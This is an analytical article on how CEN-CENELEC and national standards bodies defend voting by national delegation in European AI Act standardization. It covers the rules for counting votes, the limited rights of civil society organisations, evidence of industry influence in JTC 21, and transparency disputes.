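# How CEN-CENELEC and national standards bodies defend national delegation in European AI standardization

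## Who writes European AI standards, and who votes on them?

CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) are private organisations in Brussels that adopt European standards. Each has 34 members, one national body per country. In CEN, Germany's member is DIN and France's is AFNOR. Since June 2021, CEN and CENELEC have shared a technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, whose secretariat is at DS, the Danish standards body. They say the committee's task is to develop standards for AI and related data, partly by adopting international standards and partly by writing new ones that support EU law.

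Company engineers, researchers, trade unionists and consumer advocates all work on European AI standards, but under the national delegation principle only countries vote on them, each taking a single position. The principle is disputed because the groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms take part without a vote.

### What a harmonised standard does for a company

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The articles set no accuracy figure or test method, so a company that reads only the law will struggle to tell when it has done enough.

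A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail. It is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that don't must show compliance by other means. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company's system meets the requirements the standard covers if the company follows it. This presumption of conformity does not apply before the reference is published, as the Commission stressed in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025.

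Since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it values the standardization process because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and societal groups.

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, a year before the AI Act was final, with delivery due in April 2025. By September 2024 the two organisations had reported significant delays, and the request also needed to match the Act's final wording. The Commission therefore replaced it on 23 June 2025 with the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request covers the same ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.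 The decision sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, which seems implausible because it is only about ten weeks after the decision was adopted. Slides from JTC 21's secretariat, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026.

Adopting existing international standards saves only some of the drafting work. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because it is based on a different understanding of risk.

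### From proposal to Official Journal

National members decide at the first step, when the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse the Commission's request. Each member has one delegate on these boards, which oversee all committees. CEN reported that it accepted the amended AI request within the one-month limit. Each standard must then be added to the work programme separately. Under CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a national body, a technical committee, the Commission or a European trade association may propose a standard, but the national members must vote to adopt the proposal.

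Four other organisations may join the discussion at this and every later stage: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses. They receive EU funding, and people in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after an annex to the law that governs the system, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2012).

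A working group of experts then writes the draft. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity, so an engineer sent by DIN does not speak for Germany. Under the regulations, experts should still know their country's position, to reduce the risk that the country later rejects the text. Annex III organisations also appoint experts. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on what the Act requires, but they do not draft. Seven had registered for JTC 21 when the Commission answered the Ombudsman.

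When the text moves up to the full committee, CEN's and CENELEC's members in each country together form a single delegation, which must convey a national point of view. Annex III organisations attend as observers. The chair, who has no vote, seeks consensus. If none emerges, the national members may decide by majority whether the draft goes forward, and the committee must record any sustained opposition, including from partner organisations such as ANEC or ETUC.

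The Enquiry comes next and lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time beforehand. Anyone may comment on the draft, normally through a national body, and the national bodies also vote. The committee must decide how to handle each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote and publish. Otherwise it prepares a finished text for the Formal Vote, which lasts eight weeks. Members vote yes or no without conditions and must give reasons for a no. After a yes, only obvious editorial errors can be corrected, except for rare technical fixes that the Technical Board approves to prevent a deficient standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up JTC 21's key drafts.

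From here on, the Commission decides, and the national bodies have no vote. Its AI Office, which supervises the Act, checks the standard against the law and the request. In February 2025, officials did a trial check of all the drafts that existed then and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. If a standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference without delay. If not, the Commission can withhold citation and consider common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself. A Member State or the European Parliament may also formally object to a standard, before or after citation, and the Commission then rules on the objection.

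### How a mirror committee forms a national position

Each country decides its vote in a mirror committee, a group under the national standards body that follows one European committee and settles the country's comments on its work. CEN and CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) states that European partnerships do not replace this national work, because it determines how countries vote.

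Suppose a German maker of medical software objects to a clause on logging in a draft standard. It can comment through DIN during the Enquiry, or join the German mirror committee and argue that Germany should vote against the draft. If the rest of the committee disagrees, DIN may not submit the objection as a German comment, because the JTC 21 secretariat asks national bodies to ensure their comments reflect national consensus. The firm would then have to raise it through an expert in the working group.

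A delegation's view must take account of "all interests affected by the work", but the common regulations let each national body set the mix of seats, fee scale and voting rule for its mirror committee. Regulation 1025/2012 also requires national bodies to make access easier for small firms, for instance by letting them take part without becoming members, offering free or reduced-rate participation, or giving them drafts free of charge. It doesn't require any particular one of these measures, so the terms can differ between countries.

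That freedom makes the quality of national representation uneven. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge in their guidance page, *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, that the expertise needed to represent societal groups and small firms nationally "is often weak or absent". ETUC says in its part of CEN and CENELEC's slides, *Annex III Organizations* (2026), that it can influence votes through the national bodies but does not have 34 experts, one for each body.

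### Counting the votes

A standard has to pass two tests, one that treats countries equally and one that gives large countries more weight. Abstentions count in neither.

- In CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority of the members voting must be in favour, along with at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights run from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

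When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all 34 members, then separately count those of the 29 members from the European Economic Area, or EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The other five members are from Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. If the EEA count passes, the standard passes, even if the full count fails. If only the full count passes, the result is "pending". According to CEN and CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the technical committee then has two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to the Technical Board. If the Board finds no consensus, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote.

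Suppose that all 34 members take part in a Formal Vote on a requested AI standard, and that Germany, France and Italy vote no while everyone else votes yes. The standard passes the headcount test easily, with 31 of 34 members in favour overall and 26 of 29 in the EEA. The weighted test is harder to pass. In CEN, the countries in favour have 417.3 million of 628.3 million people overall, but only 245.1 million of 456.2 million in the EEA.

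| Count | CEN: population in favour (65% needed) | CENELEC: weights in favour (71% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 66.4% | 78.9% |
| 29 EEA members | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Result | Pending | Adopted |

So the same three noes hold up a draft under CEN's rule but not under CENELEC's. The rule depends on which organisation leads the draft. The lead follows the allocation of the committee's secretariat, but JTC 21 can move an individual draft to the other organisation by simple majority. The regulations present this as a matter of which organisation's tools suit the content, but it could decide the outcome of a close vote.

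Under CEN's rule, Germany and France cannot defeat a draft in the EEA count by themselves, because they hold only 33.3% of the EEA population. With Austria they hold 35.3%, which is enough to defeat it. The fourteen least populous EEA members can also defeat a draft if they all vote no, because only 15 of the 29 members (51.7%) would then be in favour, even though the fourteen hold less than a tenth of the population.

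Once a standard is adopted, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it, even if that member voted no. The exception is a standard that passes only when EEA members' votes are counted alone, which binds members outside the EEA only if they voted for it.

### What Annex III organisations may do

The four organisations may attend any technical committee or working group. Working groups write most of the wording, and the organisations' representatives have the same rights there as any other expert. SBS convenes the JTC 21 group on risk management and quality management. The four organisations also observe the general sessions of the Technical Boards. They cannot attend the Boards' members-only sessions, but they receive a record of the decisions.

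They may comment on drafts at the Enquiry and again at the Formal Vote, a second opportunity that other partner organisations lack. By the Formal Vote, however, the text is nearly final, and the committee keeps most remaining comments for the standard's next review.

Annex III organisations have a special right to submit a formal opinion, which ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have held since 2017 and SBS since September 2024. At either ballot, an organisation can declare a draft favourable or not favourable and explain why. The opinion is useful because every voter can read it while the ballot is open, when the regulations bar formal discussion of the draft in official meetings and the circulation of positions through official IT tools. The committee must consider the opinion afterwards, but it is not part of the ballot and cannot change the result. CENELEC's balloting software lists Annex III organisations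 as "Commenter", while a "Voter" acts for a national member. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025 across all its fields, 15 of them unfavourable. ETUC rarely uses the right and calls it "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

Finally, an Annex III organisation can appeal a decision of a joint committee such as JTC 21 to the two Technical Boards, provided that it contributed to the work in question. CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024) give the Boards three months to decide, and if the Boards disagree, the two organisations' shared Presidential Committee makes the final decision. The Boards consist mainly of delegates from the national bodies, so the voting members largely decide the appeal. Only a national member may appeal a decision of CEN's Technical Board itself.

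### The contrast with ETSI

EU law recognises a third standards organisation, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Unlike CEN and CENELEC, ETSI lets companies join directly and take part in decisions under their own names. Under the agreement that governs joint projects among the three organisations, ETSI takes part in decisions through its individual members, and CEN and CENELEC through national delegations.

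A 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 narrowed the gap, however, for standards that the Commission requests. In CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, only representatives of national standards bodies may now accept or refuse a request, approve the new work items it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. ETSI's corporate members can still help write these standards, but can no longer adopt them by their own votes. The Commission sent its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC, and told them to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. CEN and CENELEC could not give anyone else a deciding vote on the requested standards by rewriting their own regulations, because the EU legislature would have to change the law first.

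## Why do CEN-CENELEC and its members oppose votes for civil society?

In 2025, the Commission began preparing to revise Regulation 1025/2012, which raised the question of who should vote. In a December 2025 position paper, CEN and CENELEC "strongly" disagreed with giving votes to small firms, consumers and other societal groups. They argued that national bodies already merge all interests into one position, and that extra votes would set European positions against national ones. They also argued that a good argument often counts for more than a vote, and that national bodies serve stakeholders in their own language.

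CEN and CENELEC had taken the same position that summer in *Shaping the Future* (2025), warning that the push for speed should not weaken consensus-building or "the national delegation model".

These are joint positions, and separate statements on the question by DIN, AFNOR or DKE (Germany's national committee in CENELEC) are hard to find. Each belongs to CEN or CENELEC, but a joint paper doesn't show how strongly each member holds the view or whether some would accept a compromise.

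### Does one national position include everyone?

The national route has advantages for a small group. Suppose a Polish patients' association thinks a draft standard on human oversight is too weak. It can argue its case in Polish at PKN, Poland's standards body, without an office in Brussels or staff who can negotiate technical text in English. If it persuades the Polish mirror committee, it wins Poland's whole vote, which represents about 8% of the EEA population under CEN's rule. Language is therefore a good reason to keep national bodies at the centre, but a weaker reason to refuse ANEC a vote, because the Polish association would keep its access to PKN either way.

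However, the association must first be able to take part. Alejandro Moledo del Río, deputy director of the European Disability Forum, told a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, that many groups cannot take part on an equal footing. According to the highlights published by the EESC (2026), he cited financial barriers for civil society organisations and accessibility barriers for people with disabilities, and said that opportunities are unequal "particularly at national level". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has also pointed to the time and expertise that civil society groups need for AI standards work. The European Commission's 2025 consultation listed balanced stakeholder participation among the "major challenges" remaining under the current regulation.

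CEN and CENELEC don't claim that participation is good enough. As noted earlier, they concede in their own guidance that the expertise to represent societal groups nationally is often weak or absent. *Setting the Standard* (2025), their account of an event that November, includes the claim that no system in the world is as inclusive as Europe's, but also acknowledges that small firms and societal groups need support at both national and European level. Even if the comparison is right, Europe's system could still leave consumers out of many national committees.

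The two sides disagree more about the cause. In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers. So they offer education, for example through Edu4Standards, an EU-funded project to improve teaching about standards at universities. Education could help a group that has never heard of JTC 21, but it would do little for one that wants to join and can't afford the fee or spare the staff.

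CEN and CENELEC's December 2025 paper is neutral on fee relief, perhaps because national bodies set the fees and would bear the cost of reducing them. This neutrality is in tension with a defence of national delegation that depends on open access at national level. Regulation 1025/2012 already asks national bodies to offer small firms concessions such as free or reduced-rate participation, but those provisions give consumer associations and trade unions no equivalent claim.

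It is also difficult to check how well national representation works. CEN and CENELEC report on it to the Commission every year, but they collect much of their data through online surveys of their own members (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Although a national body can report who sits on its committees, it is badly placed to judge whether it has listened to those people.

Even with better access, counting votes by country can leave out minority interests. Suppose consumer and worker representatives hold a fifth of the seats in every mirror committee, and only they oppose a draft. If each committee decides by majority, every country votes yes, and the European result is 34 to 0. The same number of opponents concentrated in a few countries could win those countries' votes. CEN and CENELEC can reply that delegations must take account of all interests and that committees should seek consensus before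 voting. How well this protects minorities depends on the practice in each country, and the common rules leave the voting method to the national body.

EU grants make up for some of this at European level. The EU may finance the Annex III organisations' running costs, technical expertise and participation in drafting. This pays for experts in JTC 21's working groups, where a good expert can achieve a lot, but it doesn't put a consumer expert in each of the mirror committees that decide the votes. The funding is also discretionary, and ECOS (2025) asked for it to be stable.

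### Would extra votes set European groups against national bodies?

Suppose German consumer groups ask DIN's mirror committee to insist on a stricter accuracy test. The committee rejects the idea but offers a compromise on documentation, and Germany votes yes. If ANEC could then vote no in Brussels, German consumers would have influenced the result twice, once by shaping Germany's position and again by opposing it. German companies would also have less reason to offer a compromise next time, because doing so would no longer secure consumer groups' support. This scenario is the strongest case for CEN and CENELEC's view, and the memberships do overlap, since each Annex III organisation needs a mandate from national organisations in at least two thirds of the Member States to qualify for EU funding.

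The charge of double representation is weaker in countries where nobody speaks for consumers in the mirror committee, because consumers there would be represented only through ANEC's vote. Large companies can also be heard more than once, since they can take part in several national delegations.

If the four Annex III organisations each had one vote in CEN's headcount test, they could change the result only when national support was close to the threshold. In the EEA count, a draft now needs support from 16 of the 29 national members. With the 55% threshold unchanged and everyone voting, it would need 19 if all four organisations voted no and 15 if all four voted yes. The four could therefore block a draft backed by 16 to 18 national members, but not one with more support.

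The population test is harder to adapt because ANEC and ETUC don't have populations as Germany does, so any number assigned to them would be arbitrary. Leaving them out of that test would avoid the problem but give national members a second chance to defeat anything the four groups supported. CEN and CENELEC have a good argument if they mean that votes for interest groups fit badly into a system that weights countries by size, but this argument about design doesn't show that the present balance is fair.

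A change short of a vote might meet some of both sides' concerns. In December 2025, ECOS asked for "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting" to offset civil society's limited representation. One option is to require a committee to reopen a draft, or at least publish a reasoned reply, when several Annex III organisations formally oppose it. Reopening drafts could cause delay, but national members would still make the final decision, so CEN and CENELEC's objection to rival votes would not apply.

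### Can a good argument replace a vote?

Civil society organizations can often influence a standard during drafting without a vote. Experts in a working group don't vote as countries, and an ETUC expert who proposes precise wording and gives a good reason for it may well improve a clause that Germany could only accept or reject when it voted months later.

Once voting starts, CEN and CENELEC want Annex III organisations to rely on formal opinions, which cannot change the result. CEN and CENELEC (2026) state in training slides from January that the national delegation principle is "not affected" by an opinion. They thus designed the opinion to let societal groups comment without giving them a vote.

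In their July 2025 position paper, CEN and CENELEC reported that 77% of the opinions submitted in 2024 were favourable. The share was similar in CEN's figures for 2025, at about 74%. This is evidence that standards bodies do not routinely override societal groups, because many more opinions would probably be unfavourable if they did.

The figure is weak evidence for anything beyond that. An organisation submits an opinion only on drafts it chooses to follow, and the slides advise organisations to use opinions "positively" and when they are participating in the work. Drafts that ANEC or ECOS had no staff to follow don't appear in the figure, and ETUC rarely submits opinions. A favourable opinion may mean that the group's arguments improved the text, that the text was harmless from the start, or that the group accepted a compromise it could not improve. The percentage also covers standards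 in all fields, most of which have nothing to do with AI or fundamental rights.

The 23% of opinions that were unfavourable matter most for the dispute over votes, because in those cases a group had made its argument and still objected. Judging whether argument is a good substitute for a vote would require knowing how often a committee changed a draft after an unfavourable opinion, and how often the national bodies adopted the draft anyway.

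The high approval rate also weakens another part of CEN and CENELEC's case. If societal groups and national bodies agree on roughly three quarters of drafts, votes for the groups would seldom set Europe against its members. CEN and CENELEC's claim that votes count for less than arguments is similarly in tension with their strong opposition to any new votes. A defender could answer that votes rarely matter but are decisive when they do, and that expecting a contested ballot changes how people negotiate beforehand. This seems right, but it applies equally to ANEC, whose arguments would presumably get more attention if it had a vote.

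ANEC and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, ask in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for a system in which societal groups "are not only present but can have an impact". They also object to how much legislators delegate to standardization. They cite the AI Act as a case where the border between lawmaking and standardization has blurred, and they want no lawmaking delegated at all. Moledo del Río went further at the March 2026 hearing and argued that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop harmonised standards, rather than the EU outsourcing them to the present system. Four votes in CEN would not satisfy critics who hold this view, because they object to private organisations settling questions of rights at all.

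### What does the 2022 amendment settle?

Current law supports CEN and CENELEC's position. Under the 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 (see the previous section), only national standards bodies can make the key decisions on requested standards, including the AI standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act.

The Commission proposed the amendment in February 2022, mainly with ETSI in mind. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Outside influence over EU standards to be curbed*, ETSI had more than 900 members worldwide. They set its work programme, decided how it used its resources and adopted its standards. A company outside Europe could therefore help decide a standard that would later give products access to the European market.

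The Commission responded by putting national bodies from the EU and the EEA in charge of those decisions. According to the news site EUbusiness, it argued that they are "best placed" to ensure an inclusive process with balanced consultation and respect for EU values, which it considered especially important in strategic areas such as cybersecurity and hydrogen. Parliament completed its first reading that November, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

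This helps CEN and CENELEC, because EU legislators adopted a rule based on the same belief in national bodies that they defend. But the worry in 2022 was about foreign companies with direct votes, not consumer groups or unions, so the amendment is poor evidence that legislators considered and rejected giving those groups votes. In its standardisation strategy, published the same month, the Commission also asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to modernise their governance "to fully represent the public interest" and the interests of small firms, civil society and users. The Commission evidently thought that national bodies should decide and that their system needed to represent more people. The Annex III organisations SBS, ETUC, ANEC and ECOS responded jointly in December 2022 with *CEN and CENELEC’s governance review in support of inclusiveness* (2022).

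The amendment applies only to standards the Commission has requested, so it doesn't justify denying societal groups a vote on other standards. The debate is also about how to rewrite the regulation, so its current requirements can't settle whether these groups should have a vote.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one. It appears to leave voting rights unchanged. The summary in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) doesn't mention votes for societal groups. According to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two business associations, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation (EBC), welcomed the fact that the proposal "broadly" upholds the current framework for inclusiveness. SBS is unlikely to have described the proposal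 that way if the proposal gave it a vote.

The Commission chose stronger participation duties instead. European and national standards organisations would have to ensure effective participation and representation for small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. This is close to what someone would propose if they accepted national delegation but thought access was its weak point. It would also give the national bodies, which hold the votes, duties towards civil society. Its value will depend on the details, especially whether a national body could meet the duty while still charging a fee that a small association can't pay.

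CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would also have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from the Greek open-technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. Outsiders could then see who helped write a JTC 21 draft, but not necessarily who sat in the mirror committees that decided how countries voted on it.

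CEN and CENELEC criticized the Commission's proposal even though they appear to have kept the vote. In an Italian version of their statement, published in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they support the aim of faster and more effective standardization but warn that several elements of the proposal could weaken the system. They call for a stronger system, "not a fragmented one", and praise a model in which industry, small firms, consumers and civil society participate together at national level.

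The fear of fragmentation is understandable, because the proposal would let work go to other organisations. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the Commission could send standardization requests to designated organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers perhaps the most important change. EUbusiness describes a more modest change, in which other organisations could contribute to technical work where needs are urgent or highly specialised. The Commission would also make greater use of outside technical specifications and keep common specifications as a fallback. If a designated organisation could develop a requested standard under its own rules, national bodies might lose influence even if ANEC gained no vote. This could threaten national delegation more than the reform that CEN and CENELEC strongly opposed in December 2025.

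Supporters see that flexibility as a benefit. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and expects open-source communities to gain from it. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ adds that many important software standards come from organisations that work openly but lack formal EU recognition.

On this question, some Annex III organisations are closer to CEN and CENELEC. SBS and its partners want to keep both common specifications and designated organisations as a strict last resort. *European standards* (Aissani and Ruiz, 2025) set out a similar position for ECOS before the proposal came out, accepting alternative routes only as a fallback and only if they were inclusive. A group that has spent years learning to work within CEN has good reason to worry about starting again elsewhere.

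SBS and its partners have their own complaints about the proposal, which they think would limit the role of European small-business representatives to standards that support EU legislation. JTC 21's main drafts would still fall within that role, because the Commission requested them. But JTC 21 also adopts international standards, and small-business experts can only influence those while the international committee is still writing them. The three organisations therefore want EU funding to keep covering experts in international as well as European work. They also fear that the cost of free public access to standards cited in EU law, which the proposal would guarantee, will reduce support for those experts.

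On 3 December 2026, SBS, SMEunited and EBC followed up with their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomed the proposal's objectives and called for stronger representation of small firms. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text, and either could propose adding the votes that the Commission apparently left out.

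## How do they answer the charge that JTC 21 is dominated by industry and closed?

The defence of national delegation depends on who sits in JTC 21's working groups and in the national mirror committees. The main evidence that companies dominate both is *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group later took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman.

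### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer the researchers' request for one. The researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in JTC 21. They added people named as participants in others' posts and a few from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
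|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The study's headline figure of 55% for industry is the sum of the first two rows. The last row is the remainder, and presumably includes public officials and staff of standards bodies.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its membership list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's involvement, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the study covers at most about 70% of them. The group sees no reason to think that some people report their membership more readily than others. That seems too confident, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising their work on AI standards.

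The numbers support the charge that industry dominates better than the charge that Big Tech does. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and most of those firms had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US companies, and civil society had roughly as many representatives. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each. The study relies mainly on interviews for the claim that a few large companies dominate the discussions.

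In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and said JTC 21 was still working on official figures.

The Commission's account had changed by the time it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group had launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about the nationality, gender and interests of working group members. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

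The study and the survey could both be right, depending on how consultants are classified. The Commission doesn't define "independents", and a self-employed consultant might well choose that label. If all 24 consultants in the study counted as independents, then they, the academics and civil society would together make up 60 of the 143 people. The survey's four groups would then pass half if 12 of the 29 others were officials or independents. This is an extreme case, since the consultants include staff of Deloitte and Ernst & Young, who would hardly call themselves independent. But the comparison still depends heavily on the consultants, who, according to the study, don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

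It is hard to put much weight on the survey, because the Commission gives no response rate and no separate figure for each group, and the full results are on an internal platform. People who care about inclusiveness were probably also the most likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The Commission's earlier statement about an industry majority is also weak, because the membership list it can see names only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Companies and consultancies probably supplied about half of the experts in early 2025, perhaps somewhat more. CEN and CENELEC could make this estimate more precise by publishing the full survey results.

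The Commission also defends industry's large role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineers and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It adds that civil society is much better represented in JTC 21 than in work on other product safety laws. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also take part. ECOS mostly monitors the work. EU grants for standardization in all fields average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS.

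These are good reasons to include many company engineers, but the comparison with other product laws is a weak test. As Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris have observed, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. An engineer can say how to measure a recruitment tool's error rates for men and women, but has no special authority on how large a difference is acceptable.

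### Can one company speak through several countries?

A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch, and it can afford the fees fairly easily. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties described this to Corporate Europe Observatory. Dornier recalled an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

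An anonymous expert with long experience described people from "seven different countries" raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, when "they all have the same line manager". Unnamed sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office.

Membership lists provide firmer evidence. A few national bodies publish who sits on their AI committees, and the researchers examined three:

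- In France, more than half of the members of AFNOR's committee came from industry and 4% from civil society.
- In the United Kingdom, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two people came from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Philips alone had more branches on the list than there were civil society organisations.

Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM were on both the French and the British committees, so one company can take part in forming more than one national position. This doesn't prove that these companies coordinate their staff across countries or get their way in any of them.

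Mirror committees decide how countries vote, so these lists matter more to the dispute about voting than either count of JTC 21. The March 2025 survey covered only the European working groups, so even a balanced result would not answer this criticism. The lists cover only three of 34 countries, and other committees may be more or less balanced. Formal membership may also understate the advantage of large firms. An anonymous officer from one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

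CEN and CENELEC's written reply to the Ombudsman covers transparency and confidentiality but doesn't discuss companies that join several national bodies. Their best answer is probably the consensus rule. A Microsoft employee in Paris still has to persuade the rest of the French committee, and Microsoft gains little from having employees on ten national committees if the other members outvote them in all ten. This is reassuring where the other members have different interests, but less so where industry already holds more than half of the seats and a consumer representative may be alone.

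The study also reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. It acknowledges that the rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national committee has agreed. An anonymous JTC 21 expert thought they could still have influence through how they speak, for example by abstaining in a way that prompts others to object.

Critics have also objected to company support for JTC 21's plenary meetings, though this is a minor matter compared with who sits on the mirror committees. Microsoft co-hosted one meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission answered that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

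### Where the first draft comes from

Companies can also shape a European standard before JTC 21 starts work on it. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors represented companies. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC work.

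One dispute suggests that this advantage has limits. An anonymous expert active in both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies lobbied hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to cover the AI Act's quality management requirement. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said on the record that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission judged it unsuitable. If the expert is right, some of the largest companies didn't get the result they wanted. This was probably due in part to the Commission's power to refuse citation, which lies outside the national delegation system.

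### What can outsiders see?

CEN and CENELEC explain their position on openness in a short reply that the Commission attached to its own. They cite their rule that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. They also point to the Enquiry, which is open to any interested party. They say they have made efforts "beyond what was customary" for AI, including a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben also published a dashboard of several dozen work items and called this highly unusual for a standards committee.

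The newsletter comes from the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023 at the suggestion of SBS and ETUC. An ETUC representative has chaired the group from the start, and an ANEC representative now co-chairs it. SBS, some civil society groups, a few companies and the Commission take part in its monthly meetings. After the 2025 survey, the group proposed measures to make JTC 21 more inclusive, but these are on the same internal platform as the survey results.

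The group supports JTC 21's case because it gives critics a regular place on the committee's agenda, but it can't open the drafting to the public. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

Openness here mostly means that people may join. The Commission also said in January 2025 that anyone interested can register with a national body, ask to take part, and then see the minutes and the list of members. This fits the national delegation principle, because people get access through the same organisations that vote. Such access is of little use to a journalist who wants to check what happened at one meeting. Even for those who join, it can be slow. An anonymous expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting documents took nine months.

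The code of conduct is milder on one point than the study suggests. The study quotes it as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others. The full sentence, which the Commission quotes, applies this "when using information received but not included in official minutes", unless the person consents. The rule therefore seems meant to let people speak freely without being quoted by name, and it doesn't stop participants from saying that they are members. Some participants nevertheless understand their duties more broadly, such as the non-profit expert, who believed that even discussing who sits on the committee was forbidden.

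The Commission gives two reasons for keeping minutes and membership lists internal: data protection and copyright. Experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the finished standards. Free drafts could reduce those sales, but publishing meeting agendas or a list of the experts' employers is unlikely to, so copyright is a much weaker reason to withhold them. Data protection is a better reason to withhold personal names than affiliations, and some national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

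### Do the court rulings require more openness?

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them, and described the Commission's duty of "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that two non-profit organisations had requested, because the standards had legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the process of writing them must therefore be open too.

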